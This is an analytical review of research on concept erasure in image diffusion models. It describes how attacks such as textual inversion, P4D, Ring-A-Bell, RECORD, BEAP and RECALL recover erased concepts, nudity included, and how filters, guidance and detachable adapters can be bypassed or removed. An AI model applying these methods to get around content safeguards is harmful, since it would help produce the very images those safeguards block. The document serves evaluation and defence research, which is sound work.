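The first, Concept Inversion, applies textual inversion, a technique for personalising image generators. A user supplies a few photographs of, say, a favourite mug, and the program fits an artificial word to them. It keeps all the weights $\theta$ fixed and changes only the word's vector $v$:

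$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c(v),t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The search minimises the denoiser's training loss by adjusting the new word's vector while the network's weights stay frozen. If the word then produces the mug in other scenes, the network must already have been able to draw something very like it, though the vector may also carry part of the concept.

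In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) used web images of erased concepts to fit word vectors to unlearned models. They assumed a tester who has the weights, knows the unlearning method and has a fair amount of computing power, but may not change the model. They covered seven methods, among them ESD, UCE, concept ablation and SLD, and checked ten kinds of object with an ImageNet classifier. Averaged over methods and objects, the classifier recognised the object in 9.9% of images generated from its name and 57.9% of images generated from the learned word vector. With the unedited model, it recognised the object in 77.9% of images generated from its name.

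For churches, the rate rose from 0.8% to 87.4% for ESD and from 10.0% to 82.2% for UCE, both above the unedited model's 79.6%. The tench returned in 59.7% of images after ESD and 20.6% after UCE. For art, 50 participants rated how well images matched a painter's style on a five-point scale. Ratings averaged 1.31 for images prompted with the painter's name and 3.7 for those prompted with the learned word.

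Pham and colleagues concluded that their method could fully circumvent all seven erasure methods, but their results for objects were less uniform. After Forget-Me-Not, which suppresses attention to the concept's name, learned word vectors recovered French horns in 59.0% of images but churches in none. The experiment cannot show whether the model had lost churches or the search had failed to find a vector that would recover them.

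They also found that a word learned on a model that had unlearned Van Gogh produced his style in the original model too. Inputs seem to transfer less well the other way. Of the words for nudity that Chin and colleagues fitted on the original model, only 11.9% worked on ESD, while 81.1% of the discrete prompts they found on ESD also worked on the original. The two papers use different concepts and reference images, but this is what one would expect if unlearning blocks some of the old inputs and leaves others as they were.

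P4D searches for discrete prompts and needs the weights of both the original and unlearned models. Chin and colleagues tested it on ordinary objects, using versions of ESD that had unlearned cars and French horns. They kept only prompts for which the original model showed the object and ESD did not, then generated three images from each prompt after P4D had altered it. They counted unlearning as having failed on a prompt if any of the three images showed the object. Combining two variants of P4D, they found failures for 56.6% of car prompts and 72.7% of French horn prompts.

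Much of the success of one P4D variant needed no search. This variant adds searched words to the original prompt, and it brought cars back for 34.9% of prompts. In control tests, adding random words instead brought them back for 22.7%, and shuffling the original words for 22.5%. The other variant builds a new prompt from scratch and reached 40.4%, compared with 4.7% for random tokens alone, which is better evidence that the search helped.

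Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, searched for prompts using a text encoder such as CLIP, without access to the target model. Their method estimates a concept from the average difference between encoded prompts with and without it, then looks for words whose encoding contains that difference. On prompts about nudity and violence, they report that it raised attack success rates by more than 30% for most removal methods. Editing the denoiser does not prevent this search, because the text encoder still represents the concept as it did before.

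Zhang, Jia and colleagues released UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that requires the unlearned model's weights, in the same month as Ring-A-Bell. They too found that unlearned models could easily produce unsafe images, and later papers used the attack as a standard comparison.

### RECORD and the limits of earlier searches

These methods left some unlearned models looking fairly robust. Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that the searches were too weak. Their method, RECORD, looks for a discrete prompt $y$ that makes the following quantity small:

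$$L(y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c(y),t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c(y_0),t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta'$ for the unlearned ones and $y_0$ for the concept's name. A value of zero would mean that the unlearned model, given $y$, makes exactly the same noise predictions as the original does for "church". P4D pursues nearly the same objective, so RECORD's better results come mainly from a more effective search.

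Beerens and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They gave RECORD, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk 64 tokens each, collected 50 prompts per method and concept, and generated ten images from each prompt. They classified each image by finding which of about 50 descriptions best helped Stable Diffusion 2.1 predict the noise in it. They also searched over continuous prompt vectors with the same objective. The table gives some of the attack success rates, in percent. Scissorhands is a 2024 method that edits the denoiser.

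| Unlearned model | Name only | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECORD | Prompt vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, Van Gogh | 3.4 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 64.0 | 99.8 |
| UCE, Van Gogh | 52.8 | 67.2 | 42.8 | 97.6 | 98.4 |
| AdvUnlearn, Van Gogh | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 33.0 | 92.0 |
| ESD, church | 20.2 | 24.6 | 4.8 | 75.2 | 100.0 |
| SPM, church | 84.6 | 51.6 | 22.8 | 92.2 | 99.8 |
| AdvUnlearn, church | 1.6 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 57.0 | 100.0 |
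| Scissorhands, church | 1.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 64.6 |

The paper's claimed tenfold improvement over earlier searches roughly holds for ESD on Van Gogh's style. For UCE, the recovery rate rose only 1.5-fold, because P4D, an earlier search, already recovered the style in two thirds of images.

A low recovery rate from a search can make a model look safer than it is. After SPM unlearned churches, typing the name still produced a church in 84.6% of images, yet P4D produced one in only 51.6% and UnlearnDiffAtk in 22.8%. An auditor who reported only the UnlearnDiffAtk figure would have made a model that had barely unlearned churches look fairly safe. Prompt length also affects the rate. RECORD recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD in 64.0% of images with 64 tokens, but in only 26.2% with 16. Longer prompts did not always work better. For garbage trucks after AdvUnlearn, the rate fell from 63.8%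 to 50.0% with the longer prompt.

These rates show that some strings of real tokens still bring the concept back, and that a search can find them for most of the tested methods. They don't measure how often an ordinary user would see the concept, because people rarely type long strings of unrelated tokens.

### Working vectors near random starting points

Beerens and colleagues found continuous prompt vectors that brought back Van Gogh's erased style in every region they sampled, not just near his name. They started their searches either from "a painting in the style of van Gogh" padded with random characters or from random characters alone. In each region, such a vector lay near the starting point. Searches that began close to the name tended to move away from it. RECORD's discrete prompts made larger jumps but also stayed far from the original wording.

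They plotted these searches for ESD and state that the other models behaved the same way. The unedited model also behaved this way, and its starting points and results were not visibly grouped any differently. Stable Diffusion therefore has working vectors near random text even before unlearning, and unlearning did not noticeably reduce them.

A search can stay near its starting point and still alter the denoiser's behaviour considerably, because a prompt's 77 vectors contain 59,136 numbers and the search can change each of them a little. Most of the resulting points don't correspond to any typed prompt. The plots also include only successful searches, and the comparison had no model trained without Van Gogh. If vectors that produced his style could also be found near every starting point in such a model, finding them in ESD would be weak evidence of what it remembers.

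A defender could not repair the model by blocking a longer list of words near "Van Gogh", because the distant vectors would still be available.

### Comparing activations inside the denoiser

Beerens and colleagues then asked whether an unlearned model that produces Van Gogh's style again does so in the same way as the original model. They recorded activations at the denoiser's narrowest layer and in the block before it, where earlier research had found that activations reflect an image's meaning. Their reference was a run of the unedited model with the prompt "a painting in the style of van gogh". At each denoising step, they measured how far the activations in other runs, including one in which the unedited model drew a sports car, were from those in the reference run. Nearly all runs began from the same noise, and they averaged the results for unlearned models over 20 successful prompts.

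Unlearned models that produced Van Gogh's style from a RECORD prompt were still as far from the reference as unrelated prompts were. When prompted with the painter's plain name, the same models stayed much closer to the reference but did not produce his style.

The authors take this to mean that unlearning leaves the information in the denoiser and changes how it responds to encoded text. They describe unlearned models as deliberately misaligned, meaning that developers have trained them not to show a behaviour they are still capable of. This is suppression rather than removal, and the authors add that it could matter for copyright law, because any information the weights hold from a painter's work would still be there after the edit.

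The recovered images support this reading better than the activations do. A large distance between the activations and the reference might mean that the edited model produces Van Gogh's style through a different internal process. But the searched prompt might also cause it, because its 64 tokens of mostly unrelated text could shift the activations whatever the picture shows. Running similar searched prompts through the unedited model would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

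### Readable prompts found through queries alone

RECORD needs the weights of both models, and its prompts are not normal language. *Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a person could still recover a concept with normal-language prompts and no access to model weights or the unlearned model's text encoder. In its method, BEAP, a language model rewrites a prompt repeatedly, using scores for the images that the unlearned model returns. The scores cover the presence of the concept, agreement with the original request and visual quality.

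The paper on BEAP applied it to five unlearning methods (UCE, ESD, MACE, SPM and Receler), using 200 prompts from a standard set of nudity-related prompts. In the paper's first version, BEAP recovered the concept for 95% to 99% of the prompts, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 2% to 61% for Ring-A-Bell. The share that also met the thresholds for agreement and quality ranged from 28% for UCE to 72% for SPM.

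The abstract of that version claims an improvement of more than 60% over earlier attacks, but the averages in its table don't match that figure in either percentage points or relative terms. BEAP averages 97.8% across the five methods and Ring-A-Bell 42.0%, a gain of 55.8 percentage points, or more than double. The revised version adds UnlearnDiffAtk, which has access to the weights and scores 56.2%, which is 41.6 percentage points below BEAP.

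BEAP's claimed average of fifteen prompts per success is also too low. Each round tries ten prompts, and the table in the paper's first version lists averages of 1.7 to 4.0 rounds, or roughly 17 to 40 prompts. The revised version gives 32.1 queries per prompt, including failures, which a person could still enter by hand in an afternoon.

These success rates are not directly comparable with RECORD's, because BEAP can try up to 100 wordings before it counts a failure, while RECORD's rate covers every image from every prompt it finds. Although the unedited model produced nudity in only 50% of its images from the original prompts, BEAP's 97.8% does not mean that unlearned models show the concept more readily. The first version also scored success with the same detector that had guided the search. Such a search can find prompts that exploit the detector's errors, so the revised version uses a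 separate classifier for the final judgement.

BEAP's main contribution is to show that ordinary descriptive language can recover a forgotten concept, so developers can't dismiss the leakage as an oddity of scrambled tokens. A detector of meaningless text flagged all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts but only 26% of BEAP's, compared with 51% of the original prompts. BEAP still succeeded for 86% to 99% of prompts when it received no list of words close to the concept.

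A smaller test with golf balls shows that results depend heavily on the edit itself. Komaei Koma and colleagues had a language model write 50 prompts containing the words "golf ball". After UCE, 88% of the images still showed a golf ball, even without any search. Pham and colleagues had found golf balls in only 0.2% of UCE's images with the short prompt "a photo of a golf ball". The two teams used different detectors and may have configured UCE differently, but the longer prompts could also explain part of the gap, since the surrounding words can still evoke a concept after its name has been edited.

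### How far adversarial training helps

Adversarially trained methods should resist such searches better, and one of them, AdvUnlearn, largely resisted the earlier ones. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes in at most 7.0% of AdvUnlearn's images, but P4D recovered garbage trucks in 34.2%.

RECORD raised AdvUnlearn's rates to between 33.0% and 57.0% for the same four concepts. These rates were lower than ESD's by 31 percentage points for Van Gogh, 18 for churches and 9 for parachutes, but 11 points higher for garbage trucks. Training against one set of searched prompts evidently gives some protection against others, at least for most concepts, but the model can still draw the concepts.

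AdvUnlearn offers hardly any defence against continuous prompt vectors, because it edits only the text encoder, which these vectors bypass. Beerens and colleagues point out that a working vector must exist, since the original encoder's output for "church" is one. This makes AdvUnlearn a useful test of the search itself. For parachutes, the search over vectors succeeded in at most 46.6% of images, so a search can fail more than half the time even when a working vector is known to exist. Low success rates on other models may also reflect a weak search, so a failed search can't prove that a concept is gone.

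Scissorhands, which does not use adversarial training, was the hardest model for RECORD, with success rates of 8.6% for churches and 2.0% for parachutes. Beerens and colleagues attribute this to the method's damage to image quality, which earlier work found to be much greater than that of other methods. A model that produces poor images in general will also produce few recognisable churches, but the search over prompt vectors still recovered them in 64.6% of images.

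Receler's protection is in the denoiser and does not depend on the encoder. In the first version of the BEAP tests, Receler suppressed every golf ball when the prompt named them. Ring-A-Bell brought them back for 8% of prompts. BEAP, whose language model had to describe the object without naming it, brought them back for 92%. That fell to 66% when the image also had to match the request and look good. The detector that judged these images also guided the search, so the true rate may be lower. Even so, Receler's apparent robustness depended heavily on which search the tester chose.

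## Why does a safety filter not make a model forget?

A safety filter does not change the generator's weights, so the model can still draw a church whenever the filter is absent or fails. Guidance during generation and detachable modules have the same weakness.

### Where safety components sit

A prompt filter runs before the text encoder and rejects requests that contain blocked words or that a classifier rates as unsafe. Requests that pass go to an unaltered generator. An image checker runs after the image decoder, when the generator has already drawn the concept, and controls only whether the user sees the picture. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that users can get around both.

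Checkers also give different results on the same images. *TEA* ran two of them on images that unedited Flux generated from adversarial prompts for nudity. NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, flagged 67.9% of the images, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge safety, flagged 11.5%. After unlearning, many of the images that NudeNet still flagged showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs, so a service that relied on NudeNet would block many harmless pictures.

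Guidance works while the picture is forming. SLD adds a term to the guidance formula for a list of unwanted words, which produce the noise guess $\hat\epsilon_n$:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\hat\epsilon_\varnothing+\alpha\,(\hat\epsilon_c-\hat\epsilon_\varnothing)-\mu\,(\hat\epsilon_n-\hat\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The last bracket is the change that the unwanted words make to the guess. SLD multiplies this change by $\mu$, which adapts to the prompt, and subtracts the result. With $\mu=0$, the formula is ordinary classifier-free guidance on the original model. SAFREE, another guidance method, changes the encoded prompt instead. It builds a subspace from the vectors of the unwanted words and adjusts any token vector too close to that subspace.

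SLD and SAFREE can both steer an image away from the wrong concept. *When Safety Collides* tested SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 prompts for sexual images. Without SLD, a detector classed 67.2% of the images as harmful. SLD cut this to 3.2% with the word list for sexual content, but raised it to 72.4% with the list for hate. Its default list, which covers all seven harmful categories, only reduced the rate to 48.8%, because the directions for different categories partly cancel out. SAFREE also worked less well with all the categories (63.0% harmful) than with only the matching one (32.6%).

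Some methods add detachable parts inside the generator. One such part is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the output of an existing layer. GLoCE, for example, adds an adapter to the denoiser for each erased concept, and a gate applies it only to image features that resemble the target. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* inserts a block into the text encoder that rewrites a text vector $e$ as $\hat e$. The block outputs $\hat e$ only if $\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2$ is below a threshold, which is treated as a sign that the prompt contains the concept. Otherwise it outputs $e$ unchanged, so the model processes any prompt the block misses as the original model would.

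| Component | Where it acts | What can still draw the concept without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Before the text encoder | The whole generator |
| Image checker | After the image decoder | The whole generator |
| SLD | The noise guess at each step | The whole generator |
| SAFREE | The encoded prompt | The whole generator |
| Adapter or inserted block | Inside the denoiser or text encoder | The weights underneath |
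| Replacement text encoder | In place of the original encoder | The denoiser, once it receives the original encoder's vectors |

### What a low output rate can hide

Let $g$ be the share of attempts in which the generator draws the concept, and $m$ the share of those pictures that the image checker misses. Users then see the concept at the rate

$$s=g\times m$$

Suppose a generator draws a church in 80% of attempts and the checker misses 5% of the churches. Users then see a church in $0.80\times0.05=4\%$ of attempts. Without the checker, they would see a church in 80% of attempts.

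An unlearned model that draws a church in 4% of attempts and has no checker would give users the same result. An auditor who knew only the 4% figure could conclude only that $g$ lies between 4% and 100%, since $m$ cannot exceed 1. That range includes both a model that has largely stopped drawing churches and an unedited one.

The auditor can measure $g$ directly by switching the checker off. If only the operator can do that, the auditor can estimate $m$ by giving the checker pictures known to show churches, and then calculate $g=0.04/0.05=0.80$. This works only if the test pictures resemble those the generator makes, because a checker that catches photographs of churches may miss sketches of them. The average also hides differences between prompts. If the checker missed 1% of churches for one wording and 9% for another, a user who always used the second wording would see a church in 7.2%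 of attempts.

If each attempt has a 4% chance of showing a church and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 50 times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one.

The same arithmetic shows why using several layers is appealing. A prompt filter that lets through 10% of requests for churches would lower the rate in the example from 4% to 0.4%, if the requests it lets through are no harder for the checker than the others. Without a prompt filter, unlearning that cut $g$ from 80% to 20% would lower the rate from 4% to 1%. Guidance changes what the generator draws instead of blocking finished pictures, so its effect on an unlearned model can't be calculated this way and has to be measured.

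### Adding guidance to an unlearned model

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, added SLD and SAFREE to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had unlearned nudity or violence. The unlearning method, DUO, trains on pairs of unsafe and safe images. They made four versions for each concept, each with a different value of a parameter $\beta$. Lower values generally make the unlearning stronger but change other aspects of the pictures more.

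They expected the two defences to interfere because both depend on the same words. If unlearning has taught the model to ignore a word such as "nudity", $\hat\epsilon_n$ is almost the same as $\hat\epsilon_\varnothing$, so SLD has hardly anything to subtract.

With ESD, the formulas point to a worse conflict. Suppose the unwanted word is the erased name, the edited model meets ESD's training target exactly, and its guess without a prompt has not changed. Then

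$$\hat\epsilon_n-\hat\epsilon_\varnothing=-\eta\,(\hat\epsilon_n^{\,\mathrm{old}}-\hat\epsilon_\varnothing^{\,\mathrm{old}})$$

Subtracting $\mu$ times this quantity adds $\mu\eta\,(\hat\epsilon_n^{\,\mathrm{old}}-\hat\epsilon_\varnothing^{\,\mathrm{old}})$, which steers the picture towards the concept. This is a prediction, because Shin and colleagues did not test ESD.

Their remedy replaces the words with an embedding learned from unsafe images. They learn a separate embedding on each unlearned model with Concept Inversion, which takes about 15 minutes per model. The table shows the percentage of images that a detector rated safe. The nudity test used 95 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, and the violence test used 150 ordinary prompts.

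| Concept and $\beta$ | DUO alone | With SLD | With SLD and remedy | With SAFREE | With SAFREE and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, 250 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 98.9 |
| Nudity, 500 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 97.9 | 84.2 | 96.8 |
| Nudity, 1000 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 98.9 | 68.4 | 95.8 |
| Nudity, 2000 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 93.7 | 56.8 | 94.7 |
| Violence, 250 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 54.0 | 74.0 |
| Violence, 500 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 93.3 |
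| Violence, 1000 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 88.0 | 79.3 | 94.7 |
| Violence, 2000 | 18.7 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 57.3 | 83.3 |

The interference is less uniform than the paper's title suggests. SAFREE reduced one nudity model's safe share from 92.6% to 84.2%, a difference of eight prompts. But SLD raised the safe share from 18.7% to 58.0% for the violence model with the weakest unlearning. That fits the explanation, since a lightly edited model should still react to words such as "bleeding".

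The nudity results are harder to interpret because the experiment did not test guidance on the unedited model. *TEA* reports that a strong setting of SLD barely lowered the attack success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts on unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 98.1% to 97.2%, while SAFREE lowered it to 76.6%. Guidance therefore works poorly on these prompts even without unlearning, which could account for some of the small gains that Shin and colleagues attribute to interference.

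The remedy raised the share of safe pictures in every row but moved the pictures further from the original model's output. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, it lowered the score for the nudity model with $\beta=500$ and SAFREE from 0.65 to 0.56. At equal safety, the benefit is small. For violence, ordinary SLD on the model with $\beta=1000$ and the remedied version on the model with $\beta=2000$ both reached 76.0% safe pictures, with similarities of 0.784 and 0.788 respectively. The remedy's advantage is clearer at the highest safety levels. For nudity, it reached 98.9% with a similarity of 0.63, while ordinary SLD never exceeded 94.7%, even on the most heavily altered model.

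The remedy works only because the unlearned models still respond to some vector for the concept. A vector fitted to the model with $\beta=500$ also worked as a negative prompt on the other three models. When Shin and colleagues gave the same vector to unedited Stable Diffusion as an ordinary prompt, it produced an unsafe image.

### What happens when someone removes the part

The clearest measurements come from a method designed to be reversible. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models*, wanted model owners to be able to restore a painter's style if they later acquired the rights to it. They erase each painter with a separate change $\Delta_i$ to the key and value matrices in cross-attention. Each change has to leave the text vectors of the other erased painters alone, so $\Delta_i c_j=0$ whenever $i\neq j$. For painter $j$, the edited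 matrix then gives

$$\Big(W+\sum_i\Delta_i\Big)c_j=Wc_j+\Delta_jc_j$$

Removing $\Delta_j$ leaves $Wc_j$, the original model's response. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 250 images per painter and a classifier for artistic styles. The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier recognised the painter.

| Painter | Unedited model | All three changes applied | That painter's change removed |
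|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 100.0 | 36.4 | 95.6 |
| Cézanne | 100.0 | 18.0 | 100.0 |
| Picasso | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The other two painters stayed suppressed each time. Removing Van Gogh's change, for instance, left Cézanne at 18.0% and Picasso at 0.0%.

Edits are harder to remove individually when they weren't designed to be separable. Zhao and colleagues also erased the three painters with concept ablation, training each change separately and then adding them together. Removing one painter's change restored recognition to only 63.6% for Van Gogh, 68.0% for Cézanne and 60.0% for Picasso, because the two remaining changes also affected his style. Removing all three would still restore the original weights.

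Whether an adapter is detachable also depends on how the developer distributes it. *TRACE* (2025) trains adapters that a developer can either switch on and off or merge permanently into the model's weights, but it evaluated only the merged form. Switching off a detachable adapter would still not restore the original model, because an earlier step of the method has already removed part of the concept from the underlying weights.

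*TEA* replaces only a model's text encoder. It writes the model as $M=G\circ\tau$, where $\tau$ is the text encoder and $G$ is everything after it, so anyone who puts the old encoder back restores $M$ exactly. Researchers appear not to have tested this restoration as a separate step, but the paper measured the model with each encoder. On adversarial prompts for nudity, the average attack success rate was 92.6% with the original encoder and 1.1% with the new one. Encoders are also easy to swap in practice. Those edited for Stable Diffusion 3.5 worked in Flux without further training, where they lowered the rate from 66.2% to 24.5%, as measured with NudeNet.

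The same reasoning applies to AdvUnlearn, which also leaves the denoiser unedited. *TINA+* (2026) tested it for nudity with an attack that doesn't use text and reached a success rate of 92.4%, compared with 23.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk's prompt search. The attack reconstructs a chosen target image, so some of the content may come from that image. Still, the gap is what we would expect if the edited text encoder did nearly all the blocking.

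A part that is easy to remove can still be hard to defeat with prompts. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced AdvUnlearn, reports an attack success rate of 21.1% after editing the encoder and 64.8% after editing the denoiser. The encoder edit was more robust, yet a user could undo it by replacing that one component. *TEA* reports a similar pattern for ten erased celebrities. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 38.0% of attempts against GLoCE, which uses detachable modules, compared with 76.0% against UCE and 92.0% against ESD, which both change the denoiser's weights. GLoCE would do best of the three in a test that uses only prompts, but that test would not show what happens when someone deletes the modules.

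### Hosted services and public weights

Filters and guidance make most sense on a hosted service, where users cannot remove them. The operator can change a word list without retraining the model or affecting its response to other prompts, and can remove the list if it causes problems. The choice of words still needs testing. In *When Safety Collides*, replacing SLD's keywords for sexual content with the bare category name raised the rate of harmful outputs from 3.2% to 12.2%.

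Guidance can also outperform unlearning on ordinary requests. In the same paper, a standard set of unsafe prompts produced harmful images 44.9% of the time with unedited Stable Diffusion, 42.3% after unlearning with ESD, and 15.4% with SLD guidance. The order reverses under adversarial prompts, where *TEA* reports average attack success rates of 82.3% for SLD and 32.6% for ESD. Guidance might therefore be a reasonable choice for an operator worried mainly about accidental harm, but it would not be enough against deliberate attacks.

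Saving compute is now a weaker reason to choose guidance methods over unlearning. SLD and SAFREE need no training, but unlearning takes only about two seconds with UCE and about five with TEA, although it takes 15 hours with AdvUnlearn. Guidance also slows down every image. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Concept Acupuncturist* on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. SAFREE added 14.4% to the generation time, and TraSCE, the slowest of three methods, added 125.8%. The team estimated the extra cost at $110 to $960 per million images. Even the higher figure is only about a tenth of a cent per image, which many services could afford.

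Some developers of unlearning methods recommend using filters as well. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which proposes erasing concepts through cross-attention, suggests also filtering unsafe prompts and checking finished images. Unlearning and image checking have different weaknesses, since a checker doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt and an unlearned model produces fewer images for it to catch.

Once a developer publishes the weights, users decide which components to keep. Zhao and colleagues warned in 2024 that users could easily remove add-ons. Xiahou and colleagues treat public release as a separate threat for the same reason, so their method builds the correction into the model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, to calculate what one cross-attention block should output without the concept. It then trains the block to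 produce that output by itself, so the finished model doesn't need the autoencoder.

Xiahou and colleagues argue that an attacker would now have to alter the weights. But the method changes only one block of SDXL-Turbo, a public model, so anyone with a copy of the original could restore that block or use the original instead. Users can also bypass ESD, UCE and every other edit to an already public model by using the original. Building an edit into the weights offers more protection when the developer has never released the unedited version, because users then have no original weights to restore.

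*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a standard for both settings, under which a developer has fully removed a capability if restoring it takes about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Deleting an adapter or copying back an old encoder takes almost none by comparison. The paper adds that partial suppression still reduces risk if it makes restoration take more resources, particularly for closed models that users can reach only through an API.

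## How can an image input bring a forgotten concept back?

Most image generators accept pictures as well as prompts. A user can redraw a photograph as an oil painting, fill in a missing corner, or copy the look of a reference picture. These tools use the same denoiser as text-to-image generation, but they feed it visual information through channels that an edit to the word "church" may not affect.

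### How a picture reaches the denoiser

In image-to-image generation, the program compresses the user's picture into a latent $z$ and mixes it with noise, instead of starting from noise alone:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The value of $\bar\alpha_t$ determines how much of the photograph remains. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.36$, for example, the photograph has a weight of 0.6 and the noise a weight of 0.8. The denoiser then starts from this noisy photograph and uses the prompt as usual. The result stays close to the photograph if the program adds little noise, but keeps only the rough layout and colours if the program adds a lot.

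Inpainting hides part of a picture behind a mask, and the model fills the gap to fit the surroundings and the prompt.

An image-prompt adapter leaves the starting noise alone and works through attention. *IP-Adapter* (2023) describes an add-on for Stable Diffusion that encodes a reference picture with a separate image encoder and passes the result to newly added cross-attention layers. The output combines text and picture:

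$$Z_{\mathrm{new}}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V+\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V'$$

The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt, $K'$ and $V'$ come from the picture, and $\lambda$ sets the picture's weight. With $\lambda=0$, the system is an ordinary text-to-image model (*Exploring Textual Semantics Diversity for Image Transmission in Semantic Communication Systems*, 2025). The adapter has its own key and value matrices and leaves the base denoiser unchanged. According to *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (2025), this makes it compatible with add-ons such as ControlNet, which can make an image follow the shapes in a depth map.

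### What an edit to the text path leaves uncovered

A picture supplied as a starting latent passes through many layers that UCE doesn't edit. IP-Adapter processes pictures with its own matrices, which UCE doesn't edit either. AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, which doesn't process pictures supplied in either way.

ESD-u is more likely to affect image inputs, because every input passes through the layers it changes. But it trains on partly denoised images generated by the model being edited, and fewer of these should show a church as the edit takes hold. A noisy photograph of a real church is therefore unlike most of the examples used in unlearning.

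The denoiser's original training also counteracts the edit here, because it taught the network to remove noise from all kinds of pictures. Even a model that had never seen a church could probably clean up a lightly noised photograph of one, so results from this route are hard to interpret.

The formulas for adapters give predictions, not measurements. Text and image share the queries $Q$, so an edit to the cross-attention layers, such as ESD-x, might weaken the adapter's effect. To test this, one could attach the same adapter to the unedited and unlearned models, use a neutral prompt, and raise $\lambda$ from zero. If a church appeared at about the same $\lambda$ in both, the edit would have had little effect on the adapter.

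Flux has a similar gap, although text and image positions share one attention calculation. In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped parts of that calculation between a cat prompt and a dog prompt. Swapping the values changed the animal, but swapping the keys had little effect. Their method, a safety component like SLD, therefore subtracts the concept from the values during generation.

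In Flux, the method changes only the values at text positions, to preserve the model's general image quality. It therefore leaves unchanged whatever an input image contributes through the image positions. Zhou and colleagues report strong robustness to adversarial prompts, whether or not the attacker has access to the weights, but all of those prompts were text.

### Matching noise predictions for two pictures

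RECALL, which Liu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, is the broadest of these tests of image inputs. They tested it on 40 unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, covering ten unlearning methods and four concepts (nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes). The tester has the model's weights and one reference picture of the concept. The text prompt stays unchanged and may ask only for a painting of a historical church.

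RECALL searches for a second picture to which the unlearned model responds as it does to the reference. It adds the same noise to both latents and compares the model's noise predictions under the same prompt $c$:

$$L=\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_{\mathrm{ref},t},c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_{\mathrm{adv},t},c,t)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\theta'$ is the unlearned weights, $z_{\mathrm{ref},t}$ is the noisy reference and $z_{\mathrm{adv},t}$ is the noisy picture being adjusted. A small difference means the model would remove nearly the same noise from both, so generation should move in a similar direction. The tester then gives the adjusted picture and the original prompt to the unlearned model.

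Unlike P4D and RECORD, RECALL doesn't use the original model in its search. An attack took about 65 seconds on average, compared with about 140 for UnlearnDiffAtk. Leaving the prompt unchanged also helps the images match it. Successful images had an average CLIP score of 30.3 for RECALL, 28.0 for UnlearnDiffAtk and 25.0 for P4D.

The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the ten unlearning methods. The nudity test used 142 prompts, and the other tests used 50 each. P4D-N was the stronger of two P4D variants in every column.

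| Input to the unlearned model | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 24.3 | 59.6 | 26.4 | 19.0 |
| Reference picture only | 9.0 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 83.2 |
| Text and a random picture | 10.5 | 26.2 | 13.6 | 15.4 |
| Text and the reference picture | 27.7 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 69.2 |
| P4D-N (searched text) | 57.6 | 92.0 | 49.8 | 38.2 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk (searched text) | 63.9 | 97.2 | 62.4 | 59.8 |
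| RECALL | 80.8 | 97.4 | 73.4 | 97.0 |

(The ten published rates for RECALL on churches average 73.6, not 73.4.)

For nudity, replacing the plain reference picture with an optimised one raised the average from 27.74% to 80.77%. RECALL beat the best text search by a smaller margin, about 17 percentage points.

We can learn much less about the image route from the Van Gogh results, because UnlearnDiffAtk was almost as successful. Liu and colleagues also used a lenient measure, counting a success whenever his style was among the classifier's ten most likely answers. By that measure, 98% of the images the UCE model produced from ordinary prompts still counted as his style. UnlearnDiffAtk scored 96% against ESD in these tests, compared with 5.4% in the tests by Beerens and colleagues, who used a different classifier.

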